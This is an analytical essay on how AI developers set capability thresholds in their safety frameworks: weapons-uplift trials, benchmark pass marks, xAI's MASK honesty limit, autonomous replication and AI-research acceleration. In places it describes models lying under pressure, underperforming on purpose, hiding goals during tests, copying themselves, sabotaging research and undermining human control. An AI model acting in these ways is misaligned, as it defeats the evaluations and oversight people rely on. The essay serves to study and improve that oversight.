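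A count of failures has two advantages over a ratio. It doesn't depend on the control group, and it is closer to what matters, since one fatal mistake can sink a plan that scores well on everything else. It can also reveal changes that a ratio of scores would hide. Suppose critical failures occurred independently and at random, so that their number followed a Poisson distribution. The share of plans with none at all would then be:

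share without failures = e^(−average number of failures)

| Average number of critical failures | Share of plans with none |
|---|---|
| 6.6 (Opus 4.6) | 0.14% |
| 4.3 (Mythos Preview) | 1.4% |
| 1.8 (Anthropic's mark) | 17% |

On this assumption, the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview made a flawless plan ten times as likely, and at Anthropic's mark about one plan in six would be free of critical failures. These figures are only illustrative, because real mistakes are not independent. A person who misunderstands one step will often get the next one wrong too. Even so, a modest improvement in the average can hide a large increase in the chance of a flawless plan, which matters because a terrorist needs only one success.

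### The new threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic has a separate threshold for weapons that do not yet exist. In 2025 it covered help to state programmes with moderate resources. A model would reach it if it substantially improved what such a programme could do ("such as by novel weapons design"), substantially accelerated existing work or dramatically lowered technical barriers. Anthropic's working definition was a model that could bring a team with the skills of new PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class state weapons team.

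Anthropic revised this threshold on 26 May 2026. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model now reaches the threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is currently the main barrier to developing such weapons. A well-resourced team with such a model could carry out the whole process, from design to deployment, without recruiting the world-leading specialist it would otherwise need.

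The policy's footnotes put the number of such specialists in the hundreds and describe a team that might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top international programmes. The comparison is with a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. These figures describe the attacker and the expertise that the model replaces, but don't specify how good the model's advice has to be. Anthropic introduces both as examples, so they are best understood as judgements about who might realistically try.

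The only reason in the changelog is that the new wording is meant "to better track the threat model of concern". In February, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet developed detailed threat models showing what kind of help from AI would matter most for novel weapons. It seems reasonable to infer that it had done some of that work by May and concluded that scarce expertise was the bottleneck, but it has not published an analysis that would let outsiders check this.

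The required scale of harm also appears to have fallen. In February the company described the threat as damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19, but the current policy requires only comparable damage.

In another respect, the new wording seems to cover less. The 2025 wording listed three ways a model could be dangerous, and the new one includes only one, replacing a rare expert. If a programme already employed such an expert, a model that let this person do ten years of work in one would have met the 2025 threshold through acceleration. It would not obviously meet the new one, because it would not replace anyone. The same is true of a model that made testing or production much cheaper for a team that already knew what to build.

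Anthropic has a partial answer to this objection in another threshold in the same policy, which covers AI that dramatically accelerates large, top-tier research teams in fields including weapons development. But for now Anthropic tests that threshold only for AI research, so acceleration of a weapons programme goes untested unless the company's biology testers look for it anyway.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review, says Anthropic assessed whether the model could replace expert researchers or meaningfully accelerate them. The review agrees with the company that Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross the threshold, but points out that this conclusion rests mostly on the opinions of what may be fewer than ten experts, only three of whom commented on chemical weapons.

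The reviewers also question one of the automated tests, an RNA sequence design task. Human participants could spend two to three hours on it, while the model had a budget of one million tokens, worth about $50. The reviewers estimate that the humans had between 2 and 10 times the resources, which could make the model look weaker than it is. As with the baseline problem, the result depends on what the comparison group had to work with.

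The reviewers' strongest criticism is that Anthropic has not disclosed any independent assessment for chemical and biological weapons, although it gave outsiders a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to examine for some other risks. A threshold that depends on expert judgement needs independent assessment more than a numeric one does, because outsiders can't check a judgement by repeating a calculation. The reviewers propose that an outside assessor see all the confidential evidence and publish a conclusion, as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio has done for one of Anthropic's Risk Reports.

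## Test scores and pass rates used as triggers

An automated test costs far less than an uplift trial, and anyone who has the questions can rerun it. xAI and Magic wrote test scores into their frameworks, and Anthropic did so in 2023 for one of its thresholds. Magic probably set its score close to what the best models could do at the time. xAI gave no reason for its figures. xAI and Anthropic have since removed theirs.

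### How a pass mark can fail

Developers use a pass mark as a proxy for an ability that nobody can safely test directly, such as helping a novice make a known weapon. This assumes that the mark separates models that have the ability from those that don't.

A model may reach the threshold score without having the ability the test is meant to detect. For example, it may know many facts about viruses but be unable to guide a novice through a laboratory procedure. A model that has the ability may also miss the threshold, because the testers wrote poor prompts, left out useful tools or tested a version that refuses dangerous requests, or because the model did badly on purpose. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, treats the result of any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do.

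Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Suppose, as a hypothetical example with invented numbers, that a company tests 100 models, ten of which have a dangerous ability.

| Pass mark | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 1 | 27 |
| High | 6 | 4 | 9 |

The high mark avoids 18 false alarms but misses three additional dangerous models, so the low mark is better if a miss is more than six times as bad as a false alarm. That depends partly on whether an alarm leads only to more testing or halts a release.

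To make this choice properly, a company would need to know both error rates. It could measure them only on models whose real abilities it already knew, and such models may not exist yet for the most dangerous abilities.

Pass marks also become less useful as models improve. Once most new models score near the top of a test, the test is saturated and can't be used to compare them. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, but the company can no longer use the test to rule the danger out.

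### One restricted answer in twenty

xAI built a set of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry with SecureBio. In August 2025, it said it would deploy a system only if the system answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions. It did not say how many questions the set contained.

xAI may have allowed some answers to restricted questions because a limit of zero would have been hard to meet. Automated graders make mistakes, and the line between restricted and harmless questions is blurred. But these problems would justify a limit of 1 in 50 equally well. The set also included harmless questions, presumably to show whether a model refuses too much, but xAI set no limit on how many of those a model could refuse, so a model that refused every question would have met the standard.

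The test questions may have come from xAI's risk model, although the limit did not. xAI worked with outside experts to identify the steps towards a weapon that its models should not help with, and it could have written questions to cover those steps.

An average also doesn't account for repeated attempts. If every new wording of a question had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, an attacker would have a better than even chance of success with 14 wordings and a 95% chance with 59. Real attempts are not independent. A filter that blocks a topic may block it in any wording, or someone may find a trick that gets past the safeguards every time.

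*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique from the blog AI Lab Watch, argues that a low answer rate on a fixed set of questions matters much less than whether real users can get around the safeguards, and that xAI should have had people try. xAI had not specified whether its limit applied with or without jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives some idea of how close its models were to such a limit. On an internal set of requests that violate xAI's safety policy, the model answered 7% when it reasoned before replying and 5% when it did not. Neither rate is below 1 in 20. This doesn't show that xAI broke its rule, because the rule applied to the SecureBio questions and these requests cover a wider range of harms. But it does show how much depends on the choice of questions.

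### One lie in two

xAI's other limit was on dishonesty, which it considered relevant to the risk of losing control of a model. It would deploy a system only if the system lied in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on a public test called MASK. The test first asks a model a question neutrally to find out what it believes, then asks again in a situation that puts pressure on it to say something else. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model says yes after denying it in the neutral version, the answer counts as a lie.

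The table shows published results for three xAI models. The figures for Grok 2 and Grok Code Fast 1 appear in the AI Lab Watch critique, and those for Grok 4 Fast appear in Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page for its cloud customers.

| Model | Lies on MASK | Below xAI's limit of 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63% | No |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | Yes |
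| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | No |

xAI may simply have wanted a model to be truthful more often than not. The scores are also compatible with a less flattering explanation, that xAI picked a limit its better models could just meet. Either way, the limit was loose. Evasive answers do not count as lies on MASK, so a model can stay under 50% while seldom telling the truth. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and was honest in only 14%, with evasions and similar responses making up the rest.

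xAI released a model that exceeded the limit less than a week after publishing the framework. The framework is dated 20 August 2025, and the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 26 August. xAI did not acknowledge a breach. It argued that the model posed a low risk because it was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous fields, and that the MASK result was not a serious concern because people would use the model for coding rather than as a general assistant.

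These reasons might justify a separate rule for coding models, but the framework made no exception for weaker or more specialised models, and xAI gave the reasons only after it had the score. Because the threshold was a number, an outsider could see the breach by comparing two documents. If the framework had required "adequate honesty", xAI could have said that 71.9% was adequate for a coding model, and nobody could have shown otherwise.

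The critique's main objection is that MASK measures whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to, rather than whether it pursues goals of its own. A model with hidden goals would have strong reason to behave honestly in a test, and would pass. xAI acknowledges in its framework that a model may change its behaviour if it recognises a test.

This objection is right that a lying rate under 50% is not a good reason to conclude that people will keep control of the model. Honesty is still worth testing because developers rely on models to report on their own work. A model that lies under mild pressure is harder to supervise even if it has no hidden goals, so a high rate of lying is a reason to worry.

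### How xAI's numbers came and went

xAI had used and dropped numbers before. xAI (2025) published a draft framework in February of that year and promised a new version within three months. The draft contained example scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, according to the AI Lab Watch critique. The version that arrived six months later replaced them with the two limits on behaviour. By then Grok 4 scored well above the draft's example marks for cyberattacks. The critique suggests that xAI may have decided those tests could no longer show that a model was safe, and that it no longer needed capability thresholds for biology because it was relying on safeguards there. xAI did not confirm either explanation.

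In December 2025, xAI repeated both limits and its plan to add more, but it added none, and its June 2026 framework contains neither limit. xAI now reviews "risk tiers" for each kind of risk, includes a safety margin and reaches an "overall judgment" on all the evidence, including how reliable the tests were. It does not define the tiers in that document or explain why it removed the numbers.

Unlike the old limits, the new approach allows for the possibility that a test is misleading. But outsiders can no longer tell from a model's scores whether xAI should have released it.

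xAI has kept using MASK in altered forms. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, describes a modified version of the test, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* lists one called MASK-Rectified. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) came out on 12 August with a MASK result that the company corrected five days later. Even if the limit had survived, xAI would have had to decide what one in two meant on a different set of questions.

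### Magic's 50% on a coding test

Magic, which develops coding models, used a benchmark score to decide when its policy needed a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities. According to the passages that METR quotes, if a model scored more than 50% on LiveCodeBench at the end of training, Magic would have to add those tests and planned safeguards to its policy before developing the model much further or releasing it. If the tests were not ready by the time a model exceeded 50%, Magic would halt development until they were.

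LiveCodeBench consists of problems from three competitive programming sites. A model reads a problem and writes a Python program that must give the right output on hidden test cases.

Magic introduced its threshold with the words "Based on these scores", so it had evidently looked at how well models scored. METR lists Magic's policy among those of companies that had not yet trained frontier models and promised intensive testing once they came close. The threshold therefore probably meant "about as good as the best models available". Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026), which ranks models using Vals AI's own runs of the test, supports this reading.

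| Model | Score on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 43.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.6% |
| o1 | 50.3% |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 70.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (top score, September 2026) | 90.5% |

This is a sensible reason for setting the threshold at that level. A company whose models are well behind its competitors' adds little risk, and it can reasonably put off expensive tests until it catches up. This reasoning holds only as long as the leading models are safe enough.

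The choice of test is harder to defend, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes it as seemingly arbitrary. Magic was worried about cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that copy themselves and biological weapons. Skill at programming puzzles is somewhat relevant to the first three but has very little to do with biological weapons.

Magic also described what a dangerous model would look like, with numbers for cyberattacks. One example was a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find new vulnerabilities or break critical infrastructure. Another was a model that would give a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing, a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. Magic called these levels illustrative. A score of 50% on puzzles seems unlikely to correspond to either level,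 but it didn't need to, because reaching it only obliged Magic to build better tests. A false alarm would have meant some work and a delay.

The 50% mark soon stopped being a useful test of who was at the frontier. By September 2026, 117 of the 143 entries in Vals AI's ranking were above 50%, including small and cheap models, and the company had stopped running the test on new releases because scores had saturated. LiveCodeBench also keeps adding problems, so a score of 50% may reflect different levels of skill on different versions.

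In the ranking, Grok 4 Fast scored 46% without reasoning and 79% with it. A developer that tested the model only without reasoning would have stayed below Magic's threshold, even though the model could easily exceed it with reasoning on.

G42, a technology company from Abu Dhabi, presumes that its model is below a capability threshold if it does worse on relevant public tests than another company's model that thorough testing has already cleared. This lets G42 use quick tests while relying on the results of more thorough ones. The cutoff is not a fixed score, so it can change as new models are cleared. The weakness is that two models with the same average score can have different strengths. A model trained heavily on biology might do worse than the cleared model overall and still be better at the one stage of weapon-making that matters.

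### Anthropic's test for autonomous replication

Anthropic's 2023 policy set a pass mark for autonomous replication, the ability of a model to copy itself to other computers and keep itself running without human help. If a model passed half of a set of tasks, Anthropic would have to apply the stronger ASL-3 protections. The company had linked this 50% mark to its sixfold safety buffer.

In 2024 Anthropic said it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. By that account the number was a placeholder, so it belongs with the figures set by judgement. That October, Anthropic turned the threshold into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but would no longer have to apply them automatically.

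There was a good case for the change. A model that can rent a server and install a copy of itself has not yet harmed anyone, and whether it could depends on its other abilities and its goals. Costly protections should not depend on tasks that the company chose before it knew which dangers it was worried about.

The change still had a drawback, because an outsider who knew a model's pass rate could no longer tell what Anthropic had to do next. The result led instead to a review whose outcome nobody could predict. Anthropic could have kept an automatic consequence and tied it to a harder set of tasks.

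Other developers also watch for self-replication. OpenAI lists it as a research category, meaning it does not yet meet the criteria for a tracked danger. Magic describes a dangerous level in words, as a model that could support itself through cybercrime and use the proceeds to make any number of copies. By 2025 Anthropic's thresholds for autonomy concerned AI research, starting with the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher.

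### Pass marks for AI research

A researcher's job is hard to test because much of it is deciding what to work on. In its system cards, Anthropic has relied on substitutes, such as testing whether a model can speed up a given piece of software or solve hard coding problems, and asking its own staff what the model could do.

When the task is to make a program run faster, the pass mark can be based on how long an expert would take to achieve the same speed-up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert could make the program run 10 times faster after a day's work and 50 times faster after a week's. A pass mark of 50 then represents a week of expert work, whereas "half the tasks" has no such equivalent. Other experts can check the figure by doing the task themselves.

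The conversion has limits, however. It depends on the experts who supplied the estimate, and a model can make hundreds of attempts and keep the best one, which no expert would do in a week. Developers can also train models on such tasks, which have a clear goal and an automatic score. A model may therefore become superhuman at speeding up programs while remaining poor at choosing which ones are worth speeding up. Coding problems with known solutions have the same weakness.

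For these reasons, a low score is more informative than a high one. A model that can't match a day of expert work on a well-defined task is very unlikely to be able to replace a researcher, but if a model can match a week of that work, the company needs other evidence to tell whether it could.

By February 2026, Anthropic no longer had test scores that could settle whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate research, so it relied more on its staff's opinions. It wrote in its Risk Report that the model could carry out long software engineering tasks to a high standard but was far from being able to fully automate research. It hoped to develop new ways of assessing research ability, "especially as current methods saturate".

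The report rated the risk from automated research "very low", the lowest of its four ratings. It rated the risks from sabotage and from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It has about 45 pages on sabotage but only five on automated research.

### METR's review of the evidence

METR published a review of those five pages in May 2026, after Anthropic shared some unpublished material with it. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found that the report did not establish this. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report's evidence alone.

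Much of the criticism concerned the staff survey. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, because too few people had taken part, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. It had found in earlier research that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", although a person who skips a question may be unsure or even lean towards "yes".

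If a company asks 20 randomly chosen employees whether a model could replace a colleague and all of them say no, as many as 14% of its staff could still think the answer is yes, at the 95% confidence level. With 100 respondents, the figure falls to 3%. A larger sample would not help if the staff all made the same mistake, such as judging the model on how they currently use it rather than on what it could do with better tools. Clearer questions could reduce that problem, and METR recommended changing the framing and the answer options as well as asking more people.

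METR's more fundamental objection was that Anthropic had asked mainly whether a model could take over research completely, when AI could speed up research a great deal before that point. Suppose models did four fifths of a research team's work almost instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace. The team would work about five times as fast, provided nothing else held it up. The danger could therefore already be growing even if a survey correctly found that no model could do the whole job of any one researcher.

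METR based its own agreement on evidence that appeared after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. It had tested the model itself, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field of research. This is reasonable evidence about a model that many people had used for months, but it could not have supported the decision to release the model. If a model could automate research, such evidence would arrive too late. METR asked Anthropic to report other indicators that would give earlier warning.

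Anthropic responded by preparing changes to the report. METR wrote a second review covering the changes it expected in the public version, but recommends that readers use the first, which assesses the report as Anthropic originally supplied it.

Anthropic has not returned to fixed pass marks, and says in its July 2026 policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its threshold for AI research now covers dramatic acceleration as well as full automation. Anthropic also suggests that developers might add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that would require lighter safeguards.

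## Doubling the pace of AI progress: how the AI research thresholds were set

Unlike thresholds for weapons, thresholds for AI research depend on how fast AI improves. Anthropic sets its threshold at double the normal rate of progress, and in 2024 it published how it calculated that rate. OpenAI's highest level requires progress at five times the 2024 rate. Neither company explains its choice of multiple where it defines the threshold.

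### Why faster research counts as a danger

A model that speeds up AI research does no direct harm, but it leaves people less time to notice and prevent harm. OpenAI warns that new capabilities and risks could emerge so quickly that its "current oversight practices are insufficient" to deal with them, and that people might lose control of the AI system. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it added its threshold in October 2024. It also thought a model able to advance AI research might soon be able to automate research in other fields.

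By 2026 the threshold covered some fields, such as energy and robotics, where fast progress could upset the global balance of power. Anthropic limits its tests to AI research for now because current models are probably strongest there and progress is easier to assess. It also argues that faster AI research alone could very quickly bring on all the other threats.

Google DeepMind named three further concerns in September 2025. Models that can accelerate research may also be better at undermining human control. Companies would have a stronger incentive to deploy such models widely, which adds risk. Anyone who misused one could build other powerful models without taking precautions. Google DeepMind had already included machine learning research in its first framework in May 2024, according to AGORA, five months before Anthropic added its threshold.

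These arguments are why the trigger is a rate. Oversight fails when capabilities arrive faster than people can test models and build protections, and a company can't tell from any fixed level of ability when that will happen. If the pace of progress doubles, the same safety buffer gives half as much warning.

The drawback is that a company can measure a faster rate only after progress has sped up. OpenAI calls its rate a "lagging indicator" and pairs it with a "leading indicator", a superhuman research-scientist agent. Anthropic deals with the delay by counting a doubling it expects as well as one it observes.

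Setting the threshold as a rate also lets Google DeepMind use its own speed of progress as evidence, in addition to test scores. It can do this because it does not expect any outside group to put much more effort into AI research than it does. When a company tests for help with weapons, by contrast, it has to allow for outsiders who try harder than its own testers to get dangerous answers.

### Anthropic's calculation of October 2024

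Anthropic would consider its 2024 threshold crossed if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew, or was projected to grow, as much in one year as in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic calculated the average by multiplying three estimates.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Where the figure came from |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | 4.2-fold | Analysis by Epoch AI |
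| More efficient algorithms | 2.8-fold | Analysis by Epoch AI |
| Improvements after training | 3-fold | Anthropic's own "informal estimate" |
| All three together | 35-fold | 4.2 × 2.8 × 3 |

Over two such years, effective compute would grow about 1,245-fold (35.3 × 35.3), which Anthropic wrote as "~1000x". The rounding hardly matters, because 1,000-fold growth would take 1.94 years at the normal rate.

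The informal estimate matters more. The last column of the next table shows how many normal years of progress a 1,000-fold increase would represent if improvements after training were worth more or less than Anthropic thought.

| Growth per year from improvements after training | Total growth in one normal year | Total growth in two normal years | Normal years in a 1,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
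| None | 12-fold | 138-fold | 2.8 |
| 2-fold | 24-fold | 550-fold | 2.2 |
| 3-fold (Anthropic's estimate) | 35-fold | 1,245-fold | 1.9 |
| 5-fold | 59-fold | 3,460-fold | 1.7 |

Raising the estimate from two to five increases the two-year total more than sixfold, while the number of normal years falls only from 2.2 to 1.7. "Twice the normal pace" is therefore a more robust definition than "1,000-fold", provided that Anthropic measures the normal and new pace in the same way.

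Anthropic calculated the 35-fold baseline from two measured trends and one guess, but chose the doubling by judgement. The same calculation would have worked with one and a half years of progress, giving about 210-fold, or with three, giving about 44,000-fold.

The numerical test also did not require that AI cause the growth, although the threshold was about a model's ability to "cause" dramatic acceleration. If developers had suddenly bought far more chips, effective compute could have grown 1,000-fold without any help from AI. That would have required training compute to grow about 120-fold in a year, so the gap was mostly theoretical, but Anthropic later closed it.

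Anthropic could rule out the threshold by showing that its model was unable to complete a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. It did not plan to measure the growth of the world's best model each time it tested one of its own. Using the tasks as a shortcut was sensible because a model that can't do a day's work by itself is unlikely to double the pace of a whole field. If a model passed, Anthropic would have to start testing for the threshold properly, but passing would not show that the model had crossed it.

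### Why two, and why five

OpenAI has two levels for AI research. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it can fully automate AI research. One sign OpenAI looks for is the fivefold pace, kept up for several months and measured by improvements as large as the step from its o1 model to o3.

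Google DeepMind gives no figure for how much AI progress would have to speed up. Its 2025 and 2026 frameworks both refer to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", without specifying which years count as historical. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels to identify the threats that need the strictest handling, but the wording could still mean progress that is 20% faster or three times as fast.

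The next table compares twofold and fivefold speedups, using Anthropic's figure of 35-fold growth in effective compute per year as the normal pace. The comparison is rough because OpenAI counts generations of models rather than effective compute and uses 2024 as its baseline.

| Pace of progress | Growth in three months | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.4-fold | 35-fold |
| Double (Anthropic) | 5.9-fold | 1,245-fold |
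| Five times (OpenAI) | 86-fold | 55 million-fold |

The thresholds probably differ because the two companies are looking for different events. Anthropic wants to catch the "onset" of dramatic self-improvement, whereas OpenAI's fivefold pace describes research that AI has already automated. This is an inference, but it fits OpenAI's framework, in which the High level is the early warning. By that level, OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on the safety research and security it will need at the Critical level.

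Anthropic may have chosen two because estimates of the normal pace are so rough that a company could easily mistake measurement error for a 20% or 30% speed-up. Two is the first whole number clearly above that error, and it is easy to explain. Anthropic has not said that this was its reason.

A company could derive the multiple from the danger that OpenAI describes, which is that oversight becomes too slow. Suppose its tests give a warning when a model is still a sixfold growth in effective compute away from a dangerous ability. At the normal pace, that is about six months of warning. The fastest pace the company could tolerate is then:

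highest tolerable multiple = months of warning at the normal pace ÷ months needed to prepare protections

If the company needs three months to prepare protections, the multiple is two. To justify a multiple of five, it would have to be ready in about five weeks. These inputs are illustrative, but a company could estimate its own preparation time from past releases. It could then defend its multiple with evidence, and lower it if preparations took longer than expected.

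The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises OpenAI's level as too permissive and impossible to measure. OpenAI does not define a "generational" improvement, explain how to compare one release with another or say how long "several months" is. The post proposes that OpenAI halt development when a model's time horizon, as measured by METR, passes two months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

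The objection about measurement is strong, since OpenAI could always argue that a new model was less than a full generation ahead. A time horizon is clearer, and outsiders can check it, but it measures what a model can do rather than how fast AI is improving. Measuring a horizon of months would also be expensive, because testers would need to know how long people take to complete tasks of that length.

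### How Anthropic reworded its threshold in 2026

When Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in February 2026, it kept the idea of two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year but dropped the 1,000-fold figure from the threshold. The 2024 threshold was met if Anthropic observed or projected faster growth, whereas the new one required Anthropic to determine that a model "could compress" two years of progress into one, which is a judgement about the model's ability.

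Five weeks later, Anthropic changed the threshold again. The version of April 2026 introduced two separate tests, and a model that met either would cross the threshold:

- **Replacement:** Anthropic's models could take over the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost.
- **Acceleration:** AI progress is running, or Anthropic expects it to run, at double the rate it would have without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

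The condition about causes closed the gap in the 2024 test, because a doubling that came only from more chips or staff would no longer count. Anthropic also replaced the fixed 2018–2024 baseline with the rate at which AI would be improving today without AI's help. This is the right comparison for measuring AI's contribution, but the rate has to be estimated because nobody can observe it. The company described the April changes as "mostly clarificatory" but acknowledged that some were substantive.

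In July, Anthropic added a baseline it can observe. To meet the threshold, progress must now be both double the rate expected without AI and double the fastest "extended progress" Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to research. A footnote defines "extended" as at least three model generations.

Anthropic made this change because people had asked what would happen if AI merely kept progress going. If new ideas became harder to find and AI made up for the resulting slowdown, AI would be contributing a great deal, but progress might only continue at its earlier pace. Anthropic therefore decided that this case should not count.

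The table applies three versions of the rule to invented cases. In each case, AI improved ninefold a year in the past, so doubling that pace means improving 81-fold a year.

| Case | Growth expected without AI's help | Actual growth | October 2024 | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles the pace | 9-fold | 81-fold | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed |
| AI makes up for a slowdown | 3-fold | 9-fold | Not crossed | Crossed, read literally | Not crossed |
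| Developers buy far more chips | 81-fold | 81-fold | Crossed, read literally | Not crossed | Not crossed |

The July rule gives the most sensible results if the threshold is meant to detect runaway progress, as Anthropic says it is. A company whose oversight has kept up with a certain pace of progress does not face a new speed problem just because AI now sustains that pace. Anthropic also says that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

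But speed is only part of the danger. In the slowdown case, AI would be doing much of the research, so it would have more opportunity to sabotage the work and people would understand less of it. Anthropic's separate threshold for sabotage covers some of this concern. The pace could also jump almost at once if whatever was slowing progress disappeared, for example because a chip shortage ended.

The July version is also harder to meet because its baseline is the fastest period on record, which is at least as fast as the average. If the fastest three generations had improved 60-fold a year, double that pace would be 3,600-fold a year, compared with 1,245-fold for double the 2018–2024 average. Requiring three generations limits this effect, since a single exceptional release cannot set the baseline. Anthropic does not say why it chose three.

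The other change is that the April version required only that a continuing trend "could" lead to even greater acceleration, while the July version required that this "seems likely". The changelog does not list this change separately.

These details matter because Anthropic uses the threshold to define a "highly capable" model. Once a model meets that definition, Anthropic must get an external review of any Risk Report on it that has significant redactions. Anthropic has also promised that if it has such a model and is clearly ahead of its competitors, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. A threshold that is harder to meet therefore postpones both duties.

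Anthropic's 2024 definition measured progress by the effective compute of the world's most capable model. The company now refers to "AI aggregate capabilities" without naming a measure or saying whether it means its own models or everyone's. If one company automated its research and the others did not, its progress might double while progress across the industry rose only slightly.

### Replacing the research staff at up to five times the cost

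Under Anthropic's replacement test, costs are competitive if they are "within a factor of 5", which presumably means that models could cost up to five times as much as the staff they replace. Google DeepMind has a similar level for models that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, but it requires "approximately comparable" costs. On cost alone, models would therefore meet Anthropic's test earlier.

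Anthropic does not explain why it chose a factor of five. One reason to allow a higher cost is that AI tends to get cheaper. If the cost of a given level of performance fell 2.8-fold a year, the rate Anthropic assumed for algorithms in 2024, models that cost five times as much as people would cost the same as people in about 19 months, giving the company that long to prepare. But a company in a race might pay five times the usual cost for research rather than wait for prices to fall.

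In another respect, the test is much less strict than its predecessor. In October 2024, fully automating one entry-level researcher's work was enough to cross Anthropic's threshold. In March 2025, Anthropic made this a separate, lower threshold, with lighter requirements than the one for dramatic acceleration. The 2026 test requires models to replace the entire research staff, including the people who decide what to work on, so a model that could do every junior researcher's job could still fail to meet it.

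### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling research

A company whose researchers get twice as much done with AI may not have reached Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic warns in a footnote that doubling the inputs to research "does not necessarily double the rate of progress".

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how large the difference is. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, and she thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She estimates that AI would at first have to multiply research labour by about four to nine to double overall progress. Her reasoning has three steps:

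1. Overall progress comes from more computing power and from better software, meaning better algorithms and training methods. AI researchers speed up only the software. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, because she is unsure how large the speed-up is and how much of it comes from AI.
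2. Researchers also need computing power to run experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments are about equally important, and that the amount of computing power for experiments does not change.
3. Under those assumptions, labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up in software. Two squared is four and three squared is nine.

In Anthropic's example, doubling the pace of progress raises a year's progress from ninefold to 81-fold. The ninefold figure combines threefold growth in computing power with a threefold improvement in algorithms. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold to reach 81-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic improvement (3 × 3 × 3). With Anthropic's 2024 estimates, the result is 2.7 normal years.

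Cotra's second assumption matters most. She uses what economists call a Cobb-Douglas model, in which each input has an exponent that reflects its importance. If a is the importance of labour, from 0 to 1, and software has to improve s times as fast, then:

labour needed = s^(1/a)

Equal importance means that a is 0.5, which gives the square. The table shows other values.

| Importance of labour (a) | Labour needed for software at 2 times the pace | Labour needed for software at 3 times the pace |
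|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 4.8 times |
| 0.5 (Cotra's assumption) | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 39 times |

If experiments matter much more than labour, AI would have to multiply researchers' work many times over before progress doubled. The model, which Cotra herself calls very simple, assumes that more thinking can always make up for fewer experiments, but some questions may be answerable only by running a large, slow experiment. AI could also help researchers choose better experiments, which would reduce the labour needed.

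In the same model, doubling labour would make software improve only 1.4 times as fast if labour and compute were equally important. In Anthropic's example, growth in a normal year would rise from ninefold to about 14-fold, far short of the 81-fold growth that doubling the pace would produce.

The four-to-nine range applies only at the start of an acceleration. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each further improvement takes more work. Companies used to offset this by hiring more people and buying more computing power. Hiring can't speed up enough to sustain a doubled pace, so AI's help has to keep growing. Cotra suggests that after several months the figure might be about 10 times, though she considers this very uncertain.

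She uses "labour" to mean how fast researchers work rather than how many there are. A tenfold increase is as if each researcher did ten days of work every day. Ten times as many researchers would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate and often wait for each other's results.

This makes Anthropic's threshold a late warning, because by the time progress has doubled, AI may already be contributing several times as much to research as people do. The gap between Anthropic's threshold and OpenAI's is larger than it looks. Under the assumptions of Anthropic's ninefold example, progress at five times the normal pace would require software to improve nine times as fast and labour to grow 81-fold. If computing power contributed nothing to the improvement OpenAI has in mind, labour would have to grow 25-fold.

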